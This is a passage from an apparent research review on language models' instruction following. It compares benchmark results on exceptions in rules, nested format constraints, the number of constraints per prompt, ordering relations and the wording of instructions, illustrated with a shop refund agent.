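Some of the new approvals went to people with 499 flight hours or an expired medical certificate. Those mistakes have little to do with nesting, which suggests that the prompt made Opus more willing to approve applicants in general instead of helping it follow the chain. With the same improved prompt, GPT-5.4 went from no errors to one. These results come from only one improved prompt. Simpson and colleagues planned to compare three others, including one with worked examples and one that has the model assess each route separately, but had not done so by July 2026.

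The 10% error rate is also weak evidence about how common errors are in ordinary cases, because 20 of the 68 spacecraft scenarios were deliberately difficult ones that the researchers added after seeing where models failed. One of the researchers, who is not a lawyer, wrote the answers for the insurance scenarios, and no insurance professional checked them.

When the researchers repeated the tests in April 2026, with the same prompts and the same model names, many of the failures had disappeared.

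| Model | Spacecraft, March | Spacecraft, April | Insurance, March | Insurance, April |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 61 of 68 | 67 of 68 | not tested | 74 of 74 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 62 of 68 | 60 of 68 | not tested | 72 of 74 |
| GPT-5.4 | 68 of 68 | not tested | 56 of 58 | 74 of 74 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | not tested | 68 of 68 | not tested | 74 of 74 |

Simpson and colleagues attribute the differences to unannounced changes to the models. Chance can't plausibly explain the improvement in Opus 4.6, given the 70 failures in March. A change in the test setup is harder to rule out, because the researchers have had trouble with theirs before. They once reported that GPT-5.3 scored 27% on a set of insurance scenarios, but corrected the figure to 64% after finding that their software had cut off some replies and counted them as errors. They also withdrew a finding about reasoning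 effort that they could not reproduce. Whatever the cause, a shop that tested its refund agent in March could not have relied on the result in April, even though most of the changes were improvements.

The researchers then wrote 20 harder insurance scenarios. GPT-5.4 got all of them right at low reasoning effort and 19 at its default setting, where it didn't reason at length on any of them. Sonnet 4.6 also got 19, and Opus 4.7 got 18. All three runs with errors got the same claim wrong, which was for damage that builders had caused while reaching a defective part. The policy restores cover for such damage on large projects, but this claim had failed an earlier condition. The models approved it anyway, so models can wrongly approve claims on exception chains as well as wrongly refuse them.

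### Longer procedures and other kinds of rule

Some instructions run to a page of conditions and repeated steps. In *LogicIF*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025) built LogicIFEval to test how well models follow such instructions. They had a language model, o4-mini, rewrite solutions to programming contest problems as step-by-step prose, replacing the meaningful names. The models under test then had to work through the steps on given inputs, without writing code or using tools. The correct answers came from running the original programs.

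A simple version for the shop might begin, "Go through the returned items in order. Skip any that are opened and not faulty. Add each remaining item's price to a total, and stop when the total passes 200." The model would have to report both the total and the number of items it skipped. LogicIFEval uses counts like this to check whether the model followed the right steps or only reached the right result. Each instruction has about seven test inputs on average, and a model passes only if it gets every output and every count right on all of them.

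The 426 instructions average 662 words each. The researchers sorted them into three levels with a score based on the original program:

score = 3*D* + 2*F* + *C* + 0.5*L*

*D* is the maximum nesting depth, *F* the number of calls to other functions, *C* a count of decision points and *L* the number of lines.

| Model | Easy | Medium | Hard | All | All, final output only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
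| GPT-5 | 90.9% | 89.7% | 74.1% | 85.0% | 93.4% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet, thinking | 81.7% | 75.9% | 51.1% | 69.7% | 87.3% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet, no thinking | 69.0% | 37.9% | 24.5% | 43.9% | 62.9% |
| GPT-4o | 38.7% | 17.9% | 5.0% | 20.7% | 35.2% |

Thinking helped Claude 4 Sonnet most on the medium and hard instructions, where it roughly doubled the score. The last column shows how many errors a check of the final output alone would miss. With thinking, Claude 4 Sonnet got the final output right for 87.3% of instructions, but in about a fifth of those cases it miscounted something along the way. An agent that reaches the right refund decision despite a mistake in its intermediate steps may get the next customer's refund wrong.

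The fall from easy to hard reflects function calls as well as nesting. The programs average about 12 function calls and a nesting depth of 3.2, so calls contribute about 25 points to a typical score and nesting about 9.5. The pass mark is also strict. If a model's errors on different inputs were independent, GPT-5's 85.0% would mean it handled about 98% of individual inputs correctly. Some failures may be due to the instructions themselves, since human reviewers judged that only 97% fully and correctly described the program. The models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may do much better.

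*RuleWeaver* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2026) compares different kinds of rule more directly. It introduces the problem with a refund policy much like the shop's, in which opened items don't qualify unless they are defective. The test gives a model a scenario, a question and 200 rules, five of which matter. The rules come from government reports, how-to guides, contracts and book summaries, and the researchers made them more complex in stages by adding conditions, negations, exceptions, conflicts or priorities.

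Exceptions were the hardest type. On average, eleven models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6, correctly applied 34.6% of rules with an added exception and 42.7% of rules with an added conflict, the easiest type. Both figures are low partly because a model also fails if it never finds the rule among the 200. But even in answers that cited all five relevant rules, models mishandled exceptions or conflicts 57.0% of the time.

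Yu and colleagues also measured depth, the longest sequence of steps in which one conclusion feeds into the next. The average score fell from 68.1 out of 100 at a depth of two to 40.0 at three and 31.2 at four. Such a chain differs from an exception to an exception, but both require a reader to keep track of intermediate conclusions. The test has only 96 scenarios, and the researchers switched reasoning off wherever they could. The scores probably understate what these models can do with reasoning on, since it made such a difference in LogicIFEval.

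### Missing an exception or applying it too readily

An agent can miss an exception that applies or apply one that doesn't. Two studies from 2026 disagree about which mistake is more common.

Zhang, He and colleagues (2026), in *SafePyramid*, tested models as moderators that read a conversation between a user and a chatbot and a numbered policy, then had to list exactly the rules the chatbot had broken. At the lowest level, each rule applies independently of the others. The next level adds exceptions, which can waive a rule, and conditional rules, which can make one stricter. The highest level rewrites the policy in invented terminology, so that models can't rely on prior knowledge of safety rules.

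| Model | Separate rules | With exceptions and conditions | With invented terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 54.0% | 35.3% | 12.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 58.1% | 30.4% | 13.7% |

Each figure is the share of conversations for which the model listed exactly the right rules. Scores drop between the first two columns partly because the policies are longer, with an average of 29 rules instead of 16. When the researchers instead asked about one rule at a time and set out the relevant parts of the policy, GPT-5.5 scored 51.5% on the policies with exceptions, slightly more than the 47.8% it scored on separate rules in the same format. It therefore seems to have more trouble finding which exceptions apply to which rules in a long policy than applying an exception once it is next to the rule it modifies.

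When the policy contained exceptions, these became the main source of error for most models. Zhang, He and colleagues examined individual cases and found that a common mistake was applying an exception because a phrase resembled its condition, even though other details ruled it out. In the shop example, a model making this mistake would treat headphones as faulty because the customer wrote "there's nothing wrong with them, no fault at all".

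Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi (2026), in *CONTEXTADAPT*, found the reverse. They gave twelve models, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5, professional dilemmas based on codes of conduct in medicine, law, finance and national security. Twenty-four of the scenarios test exceptions. In one, a solicitor's client is unconscious in hospital, a filing is due today, and the right action is uncontroversial, so the solicitor should act without instructions. In a matching scenario, the client has missed two calls but nothing is due, so the solicitor should keep trying. A third version falls near the boundary between the two. In 3.5% of the relevant responses, the models missed an exception that applied, and in 1.3% they applied one wrongly.

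Both rates are low, and the gap between them is fragile. The 24 scenarios form eight sets of three. If each rate is based on eight scenarios, with ten responses from each of the twelve models, the gap is about 21 responses out of 960, and a single confusing scenario could produce it. A related result, the difference in scores between exceptions and default rules, changed sign when Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi removed one family of scenarios.

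The designs also differ in ways that could produce opposite results from the same model. SafePyramid puts about 5.6 exceptions per policy in the prompt, all written for that conversation, so there are many phrases to match by mistake. The ContextAdapt prompts do not state the professional rule, so a model has to recall that a solicitor may sometimes act without instructions. If it doesn't, it will probably apply the default, which counts as a missed exception.

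The mix of cases also affects error counts. Suppose an agent misses 10% of the exceptions that apply and wrongly applies 10% of those that don't. If a policy has one exception that applies and five that don't, the agent will miss 0.1 exceptions per case on average and wrongly apply 0.5. The error counts alone would make the agent look far too ready to apply exceptions, even though its two error rates are equal.

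The direction of a model's errors can change with the stakes. In another experiment, Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi varied the seriousness of a threat in scenarios where a doctor must decide whether to break a patient's confidence. No threat was serious enough to meet the documented exception, so the doctor should always have stayed silent. Ten of the twelve models did worse when the stakes were higher. Gemma 3 27B gave the right answer 92.5% of the time at low stakes and 30.0% at high stakes. SafePyramid also found models applying exceptions whose conditions weren't met, but Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi's overall figures show the opposite tendency.

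The wording of the prompt can also determine the direction of a model's errors, as it did when Opus 4.6 switched from wrongful refusals to wrongful approvals. Simpson and colleagues saw a more extreme case on a contract question from LegalBench, a public collection of legal tests. About half the correct answers were "yes". GPT-5.4 answered "yes" 98.7% of the time when the prompt included worked examples and 45.5% of the time without them. Removing the examples raised its accuracy from 53.9% to 92.9%. Someone who tested only the prompt with examples would have concluded that the model was far too lenient.

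Being too lenient is also different from being too ready to apply exceptions. In the spacecraft law, two of the three exceptions favour the applicant, so a model that misses them refuses too often. The shop's clearance exception works against the customer, so an agent that misses it pays too often. The shop should therefore record both how the agent handled the exception and whether the customer gained or lost. Testing each exception on matched cases, such as two pairs of opened, faulty headphones, only one of which was sold as seen, would also keep the result from depending on the mix of cases.

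### Judging the condition and choosing the answer

A model that refuses to refund broken headphones may have failed to detect the fault, or may have detected it and still chosen the wrong answer. Thavarasa and Sukumar (2026), in *Test, then Route*, looked for these two steps inside three small open models, Gemma 3 4B, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen3-8B. Their toy rule was to output "dog" if a number is greater than 5 and "cat" otherwise. Each prompt contained the rule, eight examples and a new number.

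Their method, activation patching, copies the internal values at one layer from one run of a model into another to see whether the answer changes. Normally this can't separate the condition from the answer, because "true" always goes with "dog", so they also ran prompts with the two words swapped, where numbers above 5 gave "cat". The table shows what usually happened in Gemma 3 4B, which has 34 layers, when they copied values into a run with the original rule and the number 8, where the answer should be "dog".

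| Source of the copied values | Condition in that run | Answer in that run | Output after copying at layer 22 | Output after copying at layer 23 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original rule, number 3 | False | cat | cat | cat |
| Swapped words, number 8 | True | cat | dog | cat |
| Swapped words, number 3 | False | dog | cat | dog |

At layer 22, the output follows the condition. Copying from the run where the condition was true leaves "dog" in place, even though that run was about to produce "cat". At layer 23, the output follows the word instead. The model apparently computes whether the condition holds before it selects a word. The researchers repeated the test in six languages on all three models, and 17 of the 18 combinations met the standard they had set in advance for a separate condition step. Qwen3-8B in Tamil narrowly missed it.

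The step that chooses the answer was less separable. Thavarasa and Sukumar trained a small set of internal directions that could switch "dog" to "cat" and back almost perfectly. If these directions controlled a general choice between the "if" answer and the "otherwise" answer, they should also work for other words, but they switched the answer at most 1.3% of the time in a rule with "fox" and "owl". In Gemma 3 4B, they kept working when the rule was in Tamil or Chinese and the answers were still "dog" and "cat", so they seem to be specific to those two words. A general mechanism for choosing may still exist, but these methods didn't find one.

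If larger models work in the same way, a developer could check what a model has concluded about a condition before it acts. Thavarasa and Sukumar suggest using the middle layers to detect mismatches between judgment and action. For the airline agents that paid compensation despite five days' notice, this could show whether they had misjudged the notice period or ignored it. However, the toy rule has a single condition and no exceptions, and the analysis covered only prompts that the models answered correctly. A refund chain depends on several conditions at once, and the developer would have to read the model's judgment of each, including whether the shop sold the item as seen.

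## Constraints on parts of an output and many constraints at once

Unlike a refund decision, a product page has several parts, and the shop may want different rules for each. For example, it might ask a model to write a page about a kettle, with Description, Care and Delivery sections. The description may have at most 50 words, the care section must mention descaling, and the delivery section must not contain a price.

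The scope of each constraint here is one section. A checker therefore has to find the section before it can test anything. Let *y* be the page, *e*(*y*) the text of the relevant section, and *c* the test. Then

scoped check = 1 if *e*(*y*) exists and *c*(*e*(*y*)) = 1, and 0 otherwise

A simpler checker applies *c* to the whole page, and it can be wrong in both directions.

| Constraint | Page | Check of the whole page | Scoped check |
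|---|---|---|---|
| Care section mentions descaling | Only the description mentions it | Pass | Fail |
| Delivery section has no price | The description has a price, the delivery section doesn't | Fail | Pass |
| Delivery section has no price | No delivery section and no prices | Pass | Fail |

The last row is debatable, since a section that doesn't exist can't contain a price. The shop can settle this by requiring the section.

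Mao and Chen give a similar example, a financial report in which the "Highlights" part of the executive summary must mention "YoY" (year on year). A search of the whole report would pass any report containing those letters, even one with no executive summary. IFEval and IFBench check the whole response, so neither can test a rule like this.

### Rules inside nested structures

Mao and Chen built IFHierBench to test such rules. It has 600 prompts, 150 at each of four depths. A depth-0 prompt constrains only the response as a whole, for example by requiring a poem about a cat to be in lowercase. At depth 1, the model might have to write a rap with a section headed "Imagery" and put that section in capitals. In one depth-3 prompt, the model must write a riddle as a JSON object, a format made of named fields. The object must have a field called "target_audience" that contains a field called "Sources".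 "Sources" must be a list of three different entries, with the second in lowercase.

The table shows the share of prompts for which each model satisfied every constraint.

| Model | Depth 0 | Depth 1 | Depth 2 | Depth 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 86.7% | 49.3% | 43.3% | 35.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 78.7% | 42.0% | 28.0% | 22.7% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 74.7% | 38.0% | 14.0% | 6.0% |
| Gemma 4 26B | 63.3% | 10.0% | 2.0% | 4.0% |
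| DeepSeek-R1 | 52.0% | 5.3% | 2.0% | 2.7% |

The checker works from the outside in. For the riddle, it reads the JSON object, then finds "target_audience", then "Sources", then the second entry. If it can't complete one of these steps, it marks that part and everything inside it as failed. This is reasonable, because the second entry of a missing list can't be checked for lowercase, but it means that one outer mistake can make a model fail many constraints.

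Gemini 3 Flash lost many of its points this way. It satisfied every constraint on 33.2% of prompts but only 24.1% of all constraints, although constraint-level accuracy is normally higher than prompt-level accuracy. The deep prompts contain most of the constraints, and the model often got the outer structure of those prompts wrong. DeepSeek-R1's errors at depth 3 were more scattered. It satisfied 31.4% of the constraints at that depth, but rarely all of those in one prompt.

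Some failures of the outer format may be trivial. The sample checker in Mao and Chen's paper passes the whole response to a JSON parser, so a response that opens with a line such as "Here is your riddle" would fail every rule inside the object. IFEval's loose scoring would allow that line.

Prompts nested as deeply as the riddle are uncommon in practice. Of the 606 real prompt templates in Mao and Chen's collection that specify a format, 411 have at least one level of nesting, but only 25 have three or more.

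### Depth or simply more constraints

Deeper prompts also contain more constraints. Mao and Chen's accuracy figures imply that prompts at depths 1, 2 and 3 have about 2.8, 4.3 and 6 times as many as those at depth 0. If GPT-5.5 satisfied each extra constraint as reliably as it did at depth 0, its prompt-level accuracy at these depths would be 0.867 raised to the powers of 2.8, 4.3 and 6.

| Depth | Constraints relative to depth 0 | Expected from the number alone | Measured |
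|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.8 | 67% | 49.3% |
| 2 | 4.3 | 54% | 43.3% |
| 3 | 6 | 42% | 35.3% |

The extra constraints could explain most of GPT-5.5's fall by depth 3, but only about half of its fall at depth 1. The gap between the last two columns shrinks with depth, from 18 points to 7, whereas it would widen if each level of nesting added its own difficulty. GPT-5.5 seems to have trouble producing a structure and putting the right text in it, but little further trouble when that structure contains another. For Claude Opus 4.6, the same calculation gives 24% at depth 3, close to the measured 22.7%. For Gemini 3 Flash it gives 17%, well above the measured 6.0%, so depth may matter more for that model.

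This calculation is rough because it treats failures as independent, even though a broken outer structure violates many constraints at once. The structured prompts also use types of constraint that depth 0 doesn't have. A cleaner experiment would keep the constraints the same and change only how deeply they are nested.

High thinking effort may have helped GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 with these structures, as it may have helped GPT-5.5 with exact counts. In their reasoning on the depth-3 prompts, both models finished one branch before starting the next more often than they worked level by level.

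Scores on a newer test of section rules are much higher. *LIFT* (Goldstein, Belfer and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 models on writing documents from an outline, with separate rules for individual sections. For example, one section of a document about ice hockey had to be in German and use the word "tournament" at least three times. GPT-5.5 averaged 0.96 out of 1, Kimi K3 0.95 and Claude Fable 5 0.88. These averages include partial credit, so they aren't directly comparable with Mao and Chen's prompt-level scores.

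Rules that applied to the whole document were harder for these models, even though there were far fewer of them. GPT-5.5 scored 0.71, Kimi K3 0.84 and Claude Fable 5 0.65. A rule for the whole document has to hold in every paragraph, and the same text has to satisfy all the rules at once. The comparison isn't exact, because the two sets of rules used different tasks, and because a Gemma 4 judge scored some of the rules and agreed only moderately well with people.

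Goldstein and colleagues also kept the number of rules in one section fixed while adding rules to the rest of the document. The section's score fell by 1.5% per step for GPT-5.5 and 0.4% for Kimi K3, but by 5.5% for the much smaller GPT-5 nano. With a strong model, the shop can probably give each section of its kettle page a few rules without the sections interfering much with one another.

### From one constraint to twelve

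*Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once*, by Mariya Vasileva, measures the effect of the number of constraints without nesting them. Each prompt asked for a short text with between 1 and 12 constraints, drawn from 36 types such as an exact number of sentences, a forbidden word, or first words in alphabetical order. A program rejected combinations it detected as impossible, and other programs checked the answers of 15 models.

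Let *k* be the number of constraints in a prompt. Averaged over the models, the share of individual constraints satisfied closely followed

constraint-level accuracy = 72.0% × 0.922^(*k* − 1)

so each added constraint reduced the average to 92.2% of its previous value. Vasileva fitted this formula to prompts with one to eight constraints, and it predicted the averages for nine to twelve to within about 0.2 percentage points. At *k* = 8 it gives 72.0% × 0.922⁷, or about 41%. All eight constraints held in only 5.7% of answers.

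Models differ widely around this average. The middle columns of this table show constraint-level accuracy, and the last column shows the smallest number of constraints at which a model failed more than half of the prompts.

| Model | 1 constraint | 4 | 8 | 12 | Fails most prompts from |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 98.4% | 90.5% | 80.2% | 53.0% | 7 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 78.9% | 83.5% | 66.3% | 37.2% | 6 |
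| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 90.5% | 59.6% | 30.2% | 17.9% | 4 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 80.3% | 73.3% | 50.2% | 23.5% | 3 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 80.8% | 28.0% | 12.1% | 11.6% | 3 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 62.4% | 52.3% | 43.0% | 37.3% | 2 |

Twelve of the 15 models failed most prompts with three constraints or fewer. Performance on a single constraint was a poor predictor of performance on more. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored slightly higher than Claude Opus 4.7 with one constraint but far lower with the largest number tested.

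Part of that gap comes from the test's limit on output length. Most models could write up to 4,096 tokens, including any reasoning, but Claude Opus 4.7 could write up to 16,384. It ranked tenth with the smaller limit and second with the larger one. Some of the other reasoning models might also have done better with a higher limit.

Additional constraints lowered accuracy on sentence counts much more than on forbidden words. Models almost always wrote the right number of sentences when that was the only constraint, but did so in 54% of all the prompts that required it. They avoided a forbidden word 98% of the time when that was the only constraint and 90% of the time overall. Models can obey such a ban by never choosing one word, but they can miss a sentence count whenever another constraint makes them add or split a sentence. Vasileva found that accuracy declined about twice as fast on structural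 constraints, such as counts, as on constraints about particular words and letters.

### Why the averages do not multiply

If eight constraints each held independently with probability 0.41, all eight would hold with probability 0.41⁸, or about 0.08%. The measured rate of 5.7% is about 70 times higher.

Much of the discrepancy comes from averaging over unequal models. Suppose one model satisfies each constraint 80% of the time and another only 2% of the time, for an average of 41%. The better model satisfies all eight in 0.8⁸, or 17%, of its answers, and the other almost never does. Together they succeed 8.4% of the time, not 0.08%. In general, when probabilities *p* differ,

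average of *p*⁸ > (average of *p*)⁸

If we raise the accuracy of each of Vasileva's 15 models to the eighth power and average the results, we get about 1.5%. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 account for over 90% of that.

Differences in difficulty between prompts have the same effect within a single model. If a model satisfies 98% of the constraints in easy prompts and 62% in an equal number of hard ones, its average is again 80%. But it satisfies every constraint in 85% of the easy prompts and 2% of the hard ones, or 44% overall instead of 17%. Claude Opus 4.7 shows a similar gap. With five constraints per prompt, it satisfied 80.2% of them, so we would expect it to satisfy all five in 33% of prompts, but it did so in at least half.

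Some mistakes also make many constraints fail together. When GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 Pro failed prompts that were possible to satisfy, about half of those failures were refusals, and a refusal rarely has the right number of paragraphs or the required table. DeepSeek V4 Pro often left out the markers around its final answer, so the checkers treated its reasoning as part of the text. Its constraint-level and prompt-level accuracy were both 22.4%, so it tended to satisfy either all of a prompt's constraints or none of them.

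A shop therefore has to count its faultless product pages to find out how often it will produce one, because it can't work that out from an average in a paper, or even from its own average.

### Whether one failure causes another

Adding a constraint could reduce accuracy because particular constraints get in each other's way. Vasileva tested this by measuring how often pairs of constraints failed together. If one fails in a share *a* of answers, the other in a share *b*, and both in a share *c*, their correlation is

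φ = (*c* − *ab*) / √(*a*(1 − *a*)*b*(1 − *b*))

φ is 0 when the failures are independent and 1 when the two constraints always fail together. Vasileva calculated φ separately for each model and compared only prompts with the same number of constraints, because otherwise weak models and prompts with many constraints would make every pair look related.

The average correlation (φ) between constraint failures was 0.067 over 601 pairs. If two constraints each fail in 40% of answers, both fail in 16% when the failures are independent, and a φ of 0.067 raises this to only 17.6%. The few strong correlations had simple causes. For example, an exact sentence count and an acrostic (the first letters of the sentences spell a word) had a φ of 0.50, because a text with the wrong number of sentences fails both.

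Even when pairs of constraints are nearly independent, their weak correlations add up when eight constraints have to hold at once. In a standard statistical model where each constraint holds 41% of the time and every pair has a correlation of 0.067, all eight hold in about 0.5% of cases. Multiplying the individual rates would give only 0.08%.

In practice, there are few bad combinations of constraints to avoid, and the order of the constraints mattered little in these prompts. Success depends mainly on how reliably the model satisfies each constraint when the others are present, since planning, self-correction and retries gained at most two constraints in Vasileva's trials. If failures were independent and the shop wanted 90% of its pages to satisfy all eight rules, each rule would have to hold 98.7% of the time (0.9^(1/8)).

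### No fixed limit on the number of rules

Vasileva concludes that models stop following instructions reliably beyond five or six constraints, and points out that human working memory has a similar limit. The resemblance is probably a coincidence, because the number of constraints a model can follow depends so much on what they require.

Kutomanov argues in *Instruction Capacity* (2026) that most studies confuse the number of instructions with their difficulty. To separate the two, Kutomanov gave GPT-4o mini lists of simple rules, each of which replaced one word with another in a meaningless text. The model made 95% of the replacements correctly with up to 37 or 38 rules, but with only 18 or 19 when every word in the text needed replacing. So even with identical rules, the limit depended on how often the model had to apply them.

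Models can handle much longer lists when the constraints are easier. Kutomanov describes an earlier test, IFScale, in which models had to include up to 500 given words in a business report. The best of 20 models included about 340 of the 500 (68%). In lists of 150 to 200 words, models made more errors on the later words, so order may matter in long lists even though it hardly did in Vasileva's short ones. Kutomanov also cites a study that gave five models between 10 and 160 rules. Once there were 80 rules, almost every answer broke at least one, regardless of the list's format or its place in the prompt.

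The first two results count individual words and the third counts whole answers, so they don't contradict one another. A limit such as "six constraints" means little without the model, the type of constraint and the share of outputs that must be faultless.

### "And", "then" and "if"

The constraints in Vasileva's prompts all had to hold at once, but the order of events can also matter. An agent that issues the refund before checking the headphones violates the instruction "Check the headphones, then issue the refund."

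*Benchmarking Complex Instruction-Following with Multiple Constraints Composition* (Wen, Ke and colleagues, 2024) introduced ComplexBench, an early test of such relations. Its 1,150 instructions combine constraints through "And" (all must hold), "Chain" (tasks to complete in sequence) and "Selection" (a condition that decides which task applies). One instruction asks for an introduction to a painting. If the painting contains an animal, the model must describe the animal in Chinese. Otherwise it must give the painting's year, background and influence, in that order. Under ComplexBench's scoring, a failed step also fails every question that depends on it. The *Mona Lisa* contains no animal, so a model that follows the animal instruction for that painting fails every question about the year, background and influence.

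GPT-4 satisfied 88.1% of the requirements in "And" instructions, about 77% in those with either a chain or a selection, and 67.5% in those with both. The scoring exaggerates these differences, since one early mistake in a chain also fails the later steps. Wen and colleagues also changed the facts so that each branch of an instruction was the right one in turn, for example by making the painting one of a horse. For instructions with several layers of conditions, GPT-4 handled every version correctly only 14.9% of the time, a weakness that testing a single version would miss. These scores are historical, as the models date from 2024 or earlier.

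*ANCHOR* (Zhu, Lei and colleagues, 2026) tested whether coding agents follow rules that relate one action to another, such as reproducing a bug before changing any code. The agents had to obey rules about how to do the work while fixing problems in 358 real software tasks. The researchers tested ten models, nine of them in two harnesses. Programs and a model judge checked both the finished code and the record of the agent's actions, because the code alone doesn't show the order of those actions.

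For two requirements *A* and *B*, the three relations had these conditions and average pass rates.

| Relation | Passes when | Average pass rate |
|---|---|---|
| *A* and *B* | Both hold | 58.1% |
| *A* then *B* | Both hold, and *A* comes before *B* | 46.7% |
| *A* has priority over *B* | *A* holds, whether or not *B* does | 64.0% |

Zhu and colleagues conclude that "then" is the hardest relation, which follows from the definitions for any given *A* and *B*. "Then" requires everything "and" does plus the right order, while "priority" requires only *A*. If the requirements were equally difficult in all three rows, the figures would mean that agents got the order right in about 80% of the cases where they met both requirements (46.7 divided by 58.1). Most failures would come from missing at least one of the two requirements.

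The true figure for "then" may be lower, because the judge sometimes accepted actions in the wrong order if the agent eventually did both. The judge also agreed with human engineers less often on order and priority than on simpler requirements.

Claude Opus 4.8 in the Cline harness did best overall. It met 70.1% of the individual requirements and 63.7% of the relations, but passed every item on only 19.0% of the tasks. The last figure slightly understates performance, because an agent that correctly gives up *B* to preserve *A* passes the priority relation but still fails the separate check on *B*, and therefore the whole task.

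When conflicting requirements have no stated priority, a model has to choose between them. Vasileva included 444 impossible prompts to see which constraints models would keep. When a prompt banned a letter but required words that contained it, models included the words in 73% to 100% of cases and obeyed the ban in at most 7%. But when a prompt banned digits and required numbers written as digits, they nearly always obeyed the ban. A shop that doesn't notice a conflict in its rules may therefore get consistent behaviour it didn't choose.

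A shop can use the times in a refund agent's action log to check "then" rules, which require one action to come before another. The shop also needs a test case in which the agent issues the refund before the inspection, because a checker that checks only whether both were completed would pass that case.

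## The same rule in different words

Two people may write the same limit differently, one as "Answer using exactly eight words" and the other as "Do not use more or fewer than eight words". Any text that satisfies one instruction satisfies the other, so a model that responded only to the requirement would comply equally often with both. To test this, researchers write the same constraint in several ways, called wording forms, and run the same checker on the outputs. Any difference in pass rates beyond chance must come from the wording.

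Earlier research mostly measured how rewording affects a model's answers to questions, not its compliance with constraints. *POSIX* (2024) proposed an index of a model's sensitivity to rewording that preserves the user's intent, and noted that standard benchmarks and announcements of new models usually omit this sensitivity. Such tests are expensive because each extra wording requires another set of outputs, so *ProSA* (2024) used only three versions of each prompt on two of its tests.

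### Exactly N words

The most controlled comparison comes from WISE, Zhan and colleagues' test suite of 100 short requests, such as naming the largest planet. Each request has a target length of 5, 8, 10 or 12 words. Thirteen models answered every request three times under each wording form, and one program counted the words. Two Gemini models averaged only about three words whatever the target, and the researchers couldn't rule out a fault in how their software saved the outputs. The main results therefore cover the other eleven models.

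| Instruction | Compliance | Average error, in words |
|---|---|---|
| "Do not fail to answer using exactly N words" | 50.1% | 0.67 |
| "Answer using exactly N words" | 49.5% | 0.71 |
| "Avoid giving an answer that is not exactly N words" | 46.9% | 0.83 |
| "Never use more or fewer than N words" | 40.8% | 0.91 |
| "Do not use more or fewer than N words" | 39.0% | 1.00 |
| "Avoid using any number of words other than N" | 28.9% | 2.96 |

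The differences among the top three could be due to chance, but the other three forms are clearly worse than the direct instruction. Negation alone can't explain this, since the double negative "do not fail to" did no harm. The last form also led to larger errors, in both directions. When Claude Haiku 4.5 was asked to name the largest planet in five words, it answered the direct instruction with "Jupiter is the largest planet." Under the last form, it added "here" and went one word over. Mistral Small, asked for the square root of 64 in five words, wrote only "8".

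Some models' compliance barely changed across these six forms. Claude Opus 4.8 complied 78.3% to 82.3% of the time, depending on the form, while Claude Haiku 4.5's compliance fell from 54.7% with the direct instruction to 4.7% with the last form. GPT-5.5 did slightly better with "Do not use more or fewer than N words" (67.0%) than with the direct instruction (62.7%).

GPT-5.5's scores here are far below the 96.7% that Mao and Chen measured with high thinking effort. Zhan and colleagues turned the model's reasoning off, and WISE doesn't test whether reasoning would make a model less sensitive to wording.

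### The words around the number

To separate negation from other features of the sentence, Zhan and colleagues added two positive instructions and ran nine of the models on them.

| Instruction | Compliance |
|---|---|
| "Answer using exactly N words" | 54.9% |
| "Your answer should consist of a total of exactly N words" | 48.2% |
| "The total number of words in your answer should be exactly N" | 36.7% |
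| "Avoid using any number of words other than N" | 33.8% |

The third instruction contains no negation, yet it did almost as badly as the fourth. Zhan and colleagues conclude that negation, sentence length and the position of the number all matter. Claude Opus 4.8 had seemed immune to rewording after good results on six wordings, but in this run it complied 83.0% of the time with the "avoid" sentence and only 35.7% of the time with the positive sentence that ends in the number.

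The number's position may be too simple an explanation, though, because it is the tenth word of the second sentence and the twelfth of the third, a small shift for a difference of 11.5 points. The second sentence also keeps the phrase "exactly N words", while the third breaks it up. Across their experiments, the researchers tried eleven alternatives to the direct instruction, and these fall into three groups that don't overlap.

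| Words around the number | Wording forms | Change from the direct instruction, in points |
|---|---|---|
| "exactly N words" | 3 | −6.7 to +0.7 |
| "N words", without "exactly" | 4 | −15.2 to −8.6 |
| N is the last word | 4 | −30.5 to −18.2 |

The worst form, "Use no word count except N", reduced compliance to 18.7%. This grouping is only suggestive, because the eleven sentences were sorted after the results were known and differ in other ways too. A direct test would be to put "exactly N words" into the worst sentences and check whether compliance recovers.

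The phrase might matter partly because models have been trained on it. *Do Language Models Need Music Supervision?* (2026) provides evidence for this from a different task, writing music that satisfies several constraints at once. After training with one wording of the constraints, a model satisfied all of them 12.2 percentage points less often when they were given in a new English wording. The untrained model's rate fell by only 5.0 points. When the researchers drew each training prompt from three wordings instead of one, the loss shrank to 1.8 points, which could be chance. However, the varied training also lowered performance on one set of problems by 5.7 points.

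Ambiguity is an unlikely explanation for most of the loss, because human judges mostly agreed on what the worse sentences meant. All five judges read "no length other than N words" as an exact limit. For each of the three forms with the largest losses (21 to 31 points), 18 of the same judges' 20 judgments were that the sentence required exactly N words. But nobody asked people to write answers under each form, so awkward instructions may make people miscount more often too.

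### Keywords, ranges and JSON

Zhan and colleagues also tested three other constraints on six models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-4.1 mini. They worded each constraint as a positive instruction, as a "do not" and as an "avoid".

| Constraint | Positive | "Do not" | "Avoid" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use a given keyword exactly once | 77.4% | 55.3% | 44.3% |
| Write 8 to 12 words | 89.4% | 85.8% | 80.6% |
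| Output only JSON with the given fields | 13.1% | 16.1% | 20.6% |

Wording mattered less with the looser word limit, as one would expect, because a small miscount no longer breaks the rule. Answers that failed the keyword rule usually left the word out. With Gemini 2.5 Flash included, the share of answers without the keyword rose from 22.8% with the positive wording to 58.9% with "avoid". Some models may have taken the instruction as a ban on the word. GPT-4o mini's compliance fell from 70.3% to 9.3%, while Claude Sonnet 4.6's rose from 88.0% to 91.0%. The human judges didn't see these sentences, so some of the sentences may have been unclear to people too.

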